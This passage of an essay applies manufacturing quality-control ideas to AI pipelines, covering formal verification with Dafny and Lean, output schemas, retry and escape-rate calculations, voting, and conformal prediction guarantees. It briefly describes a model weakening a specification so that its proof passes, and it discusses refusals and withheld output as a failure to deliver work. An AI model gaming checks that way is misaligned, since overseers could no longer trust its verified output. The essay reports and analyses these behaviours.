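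Writing the program as well as the hints is harder. On 250 competition problems, the same system produced verified programs for 56.4%, including 75% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 produced them for 11.6% with a single attempt and no feedback. Extra attempts must account for some of the difference, but Dafny's messages also show which condition failed and where, which is the kind of information Shingo wanted an inspector to send back to the worker.

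Models do less well in other verification languages. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that they struggled with Verus's syntax and often cited theorems in Lean that do not exist. Lawyers have had the same trouble with invented cases, which may stay in a brief until the other side looks them up. But Lean immediately rejects a proof that relies on an invented theorem.

### What somebody has to state

The main objection to formal checks is that they guarantee only what somebody formally stated. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement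 that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a valid proof of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

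Software has the same problem. Vempaty and colleagues had Opus write programs using a method from an earlier study, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what their result should be, so Dafny confirmed little more than that they would run and finish. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separate specification of the task.

The researchers' own system requires every program to have such a guarantee, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.8% on another. A specification can be too weak to be useful. For example, if the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 will satisfy it. Faults in translating the programs or in the tests may explain some of the failures. But when the researchers examined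 1,316 programs that had passed both the proof and the tests, only 535 had specifications that matched the task.

Sometimes a correct specification leaves out something the next station needs. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs on the original competition tests, and only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Dafny had proved that the programs met their specifications, but the specifications did not require speed.

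*Sable* (2026) describes a way to prove that a particular language model, and not a cheaper substitute, produced a given answer. Checking the proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. The proof would help a customer who suspects that a supplier has switched models, but it does not show that the answer is correct.

The objection is correct, but the statement is usually far shorter than the work. The proof of Fermat's theorem took 13 million lines, but the theorem can be stated in a couple. Some statements are much longer. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Reading them is a lot of work but possible, and a mathematician who has done so does not need to read the proof.

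With a formal check, people therefore judge the statement instead of the output. This saves the most work when many outputs share one statement. Before Breen and colleagues used their 250 specifications, a language model flagged 14 as needing correction. Each correction then applied to every later attempt at that problem.

The maker must also be unable to change the statement being proved. A model that cannot prove its program correct might weaken the specification until the proof works. Breen and colleagues' software compares the specification with the original and rejects the program if any condition is missing. It also rejects commands that tell Dafny to accept something without proof.

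### Checks before the work starts

Shingo preferred to check the conditions for good work before the work began, and Dafny's "requires" conditions do this for software. If a piece of code requires a non-negative number, Dafny will not verify a program that might give it a negative one. The code supplying the number is like the earlier station on a production line, which has to meet the next station's requirements before handing over its work.

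Engineers can do much the same for a language model with ordinary software. Before a model summarises a contract, a program can count the pages and stop the run if any are missing. Before a model answers from a company's accounts, the program can confirm that the file is there and covers the right year. Without these inputs, the model may still write something plausible, and a later checker would have to notice that the figures had no source.

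Engineers can also restrict what a model sends to a tool by writing a schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts and the values allowed in each. The software that runs the model can enforce the schema as the model writes, by ruling out any next token that would break it. The model then never produces output in the wrong format, just as General Motors' welding machine never made a panel when the nut was missing. If a payment tool accepts only suppliers on an approved list, the model cannot send money to an account it has invented.

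It can still pay the wrong supplier on the list. A badly designed schema can even cause defects. If the schema requires a date and an invoice arrives without one, the model has to make one up. Engineers can avoid this by allowing "no date given" as an answer.

None of these checks requires anyone to tell good outputs from bad ones, although the argument against enforcing the rule depends on that being necessary. They prevent certain defects altogether and have no effect on the rest.

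### How much work these checks cover

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI output could be checked mechanically, but some figures allow a rough estimate. Breen and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub in June 2026 and found about 400 million files in the programming language Python and about 120,000 in Dafny, a verification language. That is one Dafny file for about every 3,300 Python files, or 0.03%. Even if all verification languages together had ten times as many files as Dafny, the total would be only 0.3% of the number of Python files.

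Tests of verified programming also tend to use small problems. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks, most of which are made up of short exercises, classic algorithms or competition problems. Its own benchmark uses real software libraries. The success rates above may therefore overstate how often verified programming would succeed in everyday work.

Mathematics should be the best case for checks that need no judgement, because mathematicians already state their theorems precisely. But only about 35% to 40% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code that might cover the main result. The share with code that does cover it may be lower, because according to Xena, nobody has systematically compared the Lean statements with the papers.

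Ordinary tests are far more common than proofs, but most of the tests by AI agents that Banik examined were weak. Schemas can cover almost every hand-off from a model to a tool, but they check only the output's form and range of allowed values. In an essay, a plan or advice, a program can confirm that the sources exist and the sums are correct, but little else.

The premise is therefore right only if partial checks don't count. Checks of a whole output cover well under 1% of software and perhaps a third of the AI mathematics in the most favourable collection. But a program can check some part of nearly every output that goes to a tool, and of many that go to people.

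Coverage will probably grow, because it was low largely for lack of labour. Few companies could commit 20 person-years to proving one thing, and AI can now write a much longer proof in days. Hales mentions a project, launched in September 2026, that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Faster proofs should help where people already know exactly what they want proved, as they often do in mathematics and parts of software. They will do little for a legal memo, because nobody knows how to state formally what makes its argument good.

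## How much a check before hand-off can guarantee

A proof checker or Freivalds' test comes close to guaranteeing that no defect reaches the next station. Most AI outputs can only be checked in weaker ways that let some defects through, so anyone relying on these checks needs to know how many.

### Twenty stations in a row

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are good, *t* the share of good outputs that the check accepts, and *f* the false accept rate. Of all outputs, a share *pt* is good and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is bad and accepted. Therefore

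escape rate = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is the earlier formula, rewritten in terms of what the check accepts. If *p* is 0.9, *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.3, the check accepts 88.5% of outputs, and about 3.4% of those are defective, compared with 10% of outputs without the check.

An escape rate of 3.4% might be acceptable at one station, but it adds up over a long pipeline. If *e* is the escape rate at each of *n* stations and errors are independent, the share of runs with at least one defect is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 20 stations, that is about half of all runs, compared with 88% if nobody checks anything. If *f*, the share of defects that a check misses, falls from 0.3 to 0.01, the share of runs with a defect drops to about 2%.

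These figures cover only runs that reach the end. If a run stopped permanently whenever a check held something back, only about 9% of runs would get through all 20 stations with the weaker check, and even fewer with the stricter one. The system therefore has to replace the outputs that the checks hold back, and having the model try again takes the fewest resources.

### Retrying until the check accepts

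Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what retrying achieves. Let *s* be the share of outputs that the check accepts, good or bad. The chance of ending up with a good output after at most *N* tries is

(1 − *e*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so nearly every job eventually produces an output that passes the check. The first factor does not depend on *N*, so retrying gets more jobs through without making the accepted outputs more reliable.

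The formula applies to jobs of equal difficulty. On hard jobs, where only one output in ten is good (*p* = 0.1), the same check accepts an average of 9.5 good outputs and 27 bad ones out of every 100, so about 74% of accepted outputs are bad. Within five tries, 90% of these jobs pass the check, most with a wrong answer.

Real work mixes easy and hard jobs, and retrying can then raise the escape rate. Suppose one job in ten is hard in this sense, and the model gets 98.9% of the others right, so that 90% of its first tries are good overall. The same check then gives the following results.

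| Tries allowed | Jobs still held back | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 7.7% |

The escape rate more than doubles because the retried jobs are mostly the hard ones. In a chain of 20 stations that retry without limit, about 80% of runs would carry a defect, which is not much better than with no checks.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how many tries a model should get at short programming tasks when the tests can pass bad programs. They let models try each task up to 200 times, took the first program that passed a basic set of tests, and then ran it on a more thorough set. A program that passed both sets earned one point, and one that failed the thorough set lost between zero and eight. When there was a penalty for bad programs, the best number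 of tries was often below ten, even though the researchers treated computing as free. For some weak models it was zero, because the likely penalty outweighed the likely gain from even one try.

The false accept rate also depends on the model that does the work. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same kind of task and found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so engineers who replace the model need to measure the rate again.

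### Stopping to repair the cause

Retrying does not change *p* in the formula, but stopping to repair the cause, as jidoka requires, raises it. Suppose a model keeps misreporting a contract because its copy is missing two pages. More tries will produce more wrong summaries until one passes the check. If somebody supplies the pages and *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the escape rate for that job falls from 74% to 3.4% with the same check.

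Retrying still makes sense when the first failure was a random slip. In the mixture above, 55% of the jobs that fail once are hard, as are 93% of those that fail twice. Stopping after one retry would let through most of the easy jobs that failed the first time, but few of the hard ones. The exact numbers depend on the mixture, but repeated rejection usually means something is wrong with the job, not just the last attempt.

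The stop has to alert someone who can change the instructions, the data or the tools. *Mistake-proofing healthcare* (Grout and Toussaint, 2009) also recommends stopping the process as a way to start reducing errors in medical care.

### Being right once and being right every time

A model that can do a task may still fail to do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, the five averaged 85.8%.

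Small differences between models on a single try became large ones over sixteen tries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. On the stricter sixteen-try measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%.

If Astra's errors had been independent, a score of 97.8% on one try would have meant only about 70% for getting all sixteen tries right. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the lost marks came from questions a model failed on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Real chains may therefore contain a defect less often than the calculation that assumes independent errors suggests, because the defects are concentrated in fewer runs. But retrying doesn't help with questions a model always fails.

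These scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also miss some of these questions. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original ones correctly, and the researchers attributed all the misses to the testers' own mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that completed a chain far longer than 20 stations without a defect. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier attempts to have one model write out the whole solution usually failed beyond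 five or six disks.

The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The call received the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy to follow, and returned one move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *v*, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the chance that the right answer wins by a margin of *k* votes is

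1 / (1 + ((1 − *v*)/*v*)^*k*).

With one wrong vote in 1,000 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run has about a 99.9% chance of containing no errors. Without voting, the same error rate would produce about a thousand wrong moves.

The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, even if a program could have repaired the format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding suspect answers made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the main danger to a voting system. One step needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer won.

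Extra samples helped here because the system required agreement among them, so a wrong answer could pass only by coming up more often than the right one. A check with a fixed false accept rate, by contrast, will pass a wrong answer if it is given enough of them. Requiring agreement works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step.

The Towers of Hanoi suits the method very well. Each step has one exact answer, so a program can count matching votes. A short description of the disks contains everything needed for the next step, and the steps are so alike that the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run. They also supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. A short ordinary program could solve the puzzle without errors, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it as a test of long chains of steps. They acknowledge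 that some important problems may not break down into such small steps. A legal memo probably doesn't, since two good lawyers would rarely write the same next sentence.

### Guarantees from past cases

Another approach is to let the system abstain, or give no answer, when it is too unsure. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold for abstaining, and it comes with a guarantee.

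Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to the individual claims in an answer. They had GPT-4 split its answers into claims, scored how uncertain each claim was, and removed the least certain ones. They set the filter's strictness using a calibration set, a collection of questions for which someone had already marked the claims as true or false. For each question, they worked out how strict the filter had to be for all the remaining claims to be true.

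Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the target is 90%. The researchers would sort the 99 required levels from least to most strict and use the 90th. A new question's required level is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in that order, so the 90th level has at least a 90% chance of being strict enough for it. This works for any model and any way of scoring uncertainty, though a poor score means removing more claims. On one set of factual questions, the share of answers with no false claims rose from 30% to 80%, and most of the claims were kept.

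The phrase "equally likely" depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means roughly that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so their order does not matter. This assumption is easy to break. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models that returned a set of possible answers, aiming to include the right one 90% of the time. When the settings stayed the same after calibration, the sets included it 90.2% of the time. The researchers then kept the questions and the trained model the same and changed only the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) or the precision with which the computer stored the model's numbers. On one benchmark, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. The drop was much smaller for other combinations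 of model and benchmark.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions change. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, where the model's ordinary error rate was above the target. The systems missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell below the target when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

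Any mistakes in the calibration marks also carry over into the guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. A query is usually marked correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, but two queries with different meanings can happen to return the same result. Systems calibrated this way to answer at most 10% of questions wrongly answered 20.0% and 17.2% wrongly, according to two human experts.

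Even a valid guarantee may be weaker than it seems. It is an average over all cases, so a system with 90% accuracy could still get nearly all the hard jobs wrong. Some guarantees also limit wrong answers only as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If a gate releases 100 of 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are defective, it meets a 5% limit of this kind, but its escape rate is 50%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aim to limit the error rate among released answers instead.

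Retrying can undermine these guarantees too. If engineers calibrate the threshold on first attempts and then let the model retry until an output passes, the released outputs no longer resemble the calibration cases. The engineers would have to calibrate the whole procedure, including the retries.

### What a clean record shows

A clean inspection record can only put an upper limit on a station's defect rate. Suppose a station has produced 3,000 outputs and a careful inspection of all of them has found no defects. If the true defect rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a record would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So the record shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95% limit after *n* clean outputs is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean outputs.

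An inspector who misses 30% of defects makes the limit worse, because 3,000 apparently clean outputs then show only that the defect rate is below about 1 in 700. The calculation also assumes that later work will be like the work already done, so the count must start again for a new model or a new kind of job. Kelly and colleagues allow for this kind of uncertainty in their own results. Several models got at least one answer right in all 136 families, but the 95% interval for that perfect score still goes down to 97.3%.

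Shingo would have objected to relying on such figures. In statistical quality control, workers measure samples at intervals, plot the results on a chart, and act when they drift outside expected limits. According to Baudin's *When to Use Statistics, One-Piece Flow, or Mistake-Proofing to Improve Quality*, Shingo wrote that he first heard of statistics in 1951 and took 26 years to be free of their "spell". He argued that the method is too slow, that it lets defects through between samples, and that it was designed to keep the defect rate steady when the aim should be to eliminate defects.

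Grout and Downs accept that checking every item gives faster feedback. But they argue that the speed of correction depends on whether managers and workers are willing to act, which no inspection method can ensure, so Shingo's complaint may apply to his own system too. They also find that statistical control works better than Shingo's informative checks when defects come from variation in a measured quantity, such as a hole's diameter. To eliminate mistakes, they favour source inspection and recommend combining it with statistics to keep unusual causes from recurring.

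Baudin thinks both sides are right about different factories. In the car-parts companies he observed, statistics and engineering helped most when 3% to 30% of parts were defective. Below 3%, moving parts one at a time helped more because it revealed problems sooner. Mistake-proofing worked best once defects were down to about 1%, and could reduce them to 15 in a million. He considers it pointless to use mistake-proofing on a process that can't hold its tolerances.

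A model that gets 10% of its outputs wrong is in Baudin's first range, which suggests improving the model before adding more checks. His figures may not apply to AI, because one model can be nearly perfect at one task and hopeless at another. Even engineers who follow Shingo and check every output need statistics to estimate *p*, *t* and *f*. They cannot calculate an escape rate without a sample of outputs that somebody has reliably marked as right or wrong.

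### The price of holding work back

A stricter check usually rejects more good work. Sandia's inspectors, for example, rejected 35% of good parts. In the original example, the check holds back 115 of every 1,000 outputs, and 45 of those are good. Over 20 stations, it would interrupt a run 2.3 times on average. If each interruption took a person ten minutes, a run would need an average of 23 minutes of somebody's time.

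A check can do more harm by holding back good work than it prevents by stopping defects, at least when there is no second attempt. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repaired software faults and a language model that judged its patches. With one attempt per fault and no check, the agent fixed 32.5% of the faults. When the judge had to approve each patch first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some patches that worked. That loss might be acceptable if a bad patch could do serious damage, but not if a programmer was going to review the patch anyway.

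There is also a minimum price for any guarantee. Suppose that a share *μ* of the model's outputs is wrong, and that at most a share *α* of the released ones may be. Even if everything the gate withholds is wrong, Kotte shows that it must withhold at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of all outputs. On one set of trivia questions, five small models were wrong 80.4% of the time on average, so a 10% limit would mean withholding at least 78.2% of their answers. On a simple task of extracting data into a fixed format, the error rate was 3.3%, already below the limit. Real gates have to withhold more than the minimum, because they also hold back some good outputs.

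False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as the maker improves. If only one output in 1,000 is bad and the check still rejects 5% of good ones, about 99% of what it holds back is good. The person who reviews the held work will learn that it is nearly always fine and may start to release it without looking, especially under schedule pressure like Boeing's. Any defects released this way count toward the real false accept rate, but a measurement of the check alone would miss them.

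### Withholding whatever cannot be checked

A check could meet Toyota's rule perfectly by releasing only outputs that a proof or a reliable device has confirmed. Whether that counts as enforcing the rule or as refusing to work depends partly on how one scores the withheld outputs. Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct even when the filter has removed every claim, because it contains nothing false. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because their questions are harmless. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

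Both ways of scoring are reasonable for their purpose, but Toyota's is closer to the second. Each Toyota station collects the parts it needs from the station before it, so a station that never supplies any has failed even if it passes on no defects. Toyota accepted stoppages only as a way to get causes repaired. Withholding an AI output enforces the rule in this sense if it leads to a repair or gets the work to somebody who can finish it. If the output is simply discarded, the next station avoids defects only because it receives no work.

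The share of work withheld also matters. A payment program that sends a clerk the 2% of invoices it cannot match to an order still does most of the job, but a system that withholds 78% of its answers leaves most of the job to somebody else. That may be the right result for some work, since a hospital might prefer no dose recommendation to an unchecked one. But a law firm that released only what a program could confirm would be able to deliver a list of genuine citations but not the memo itself.
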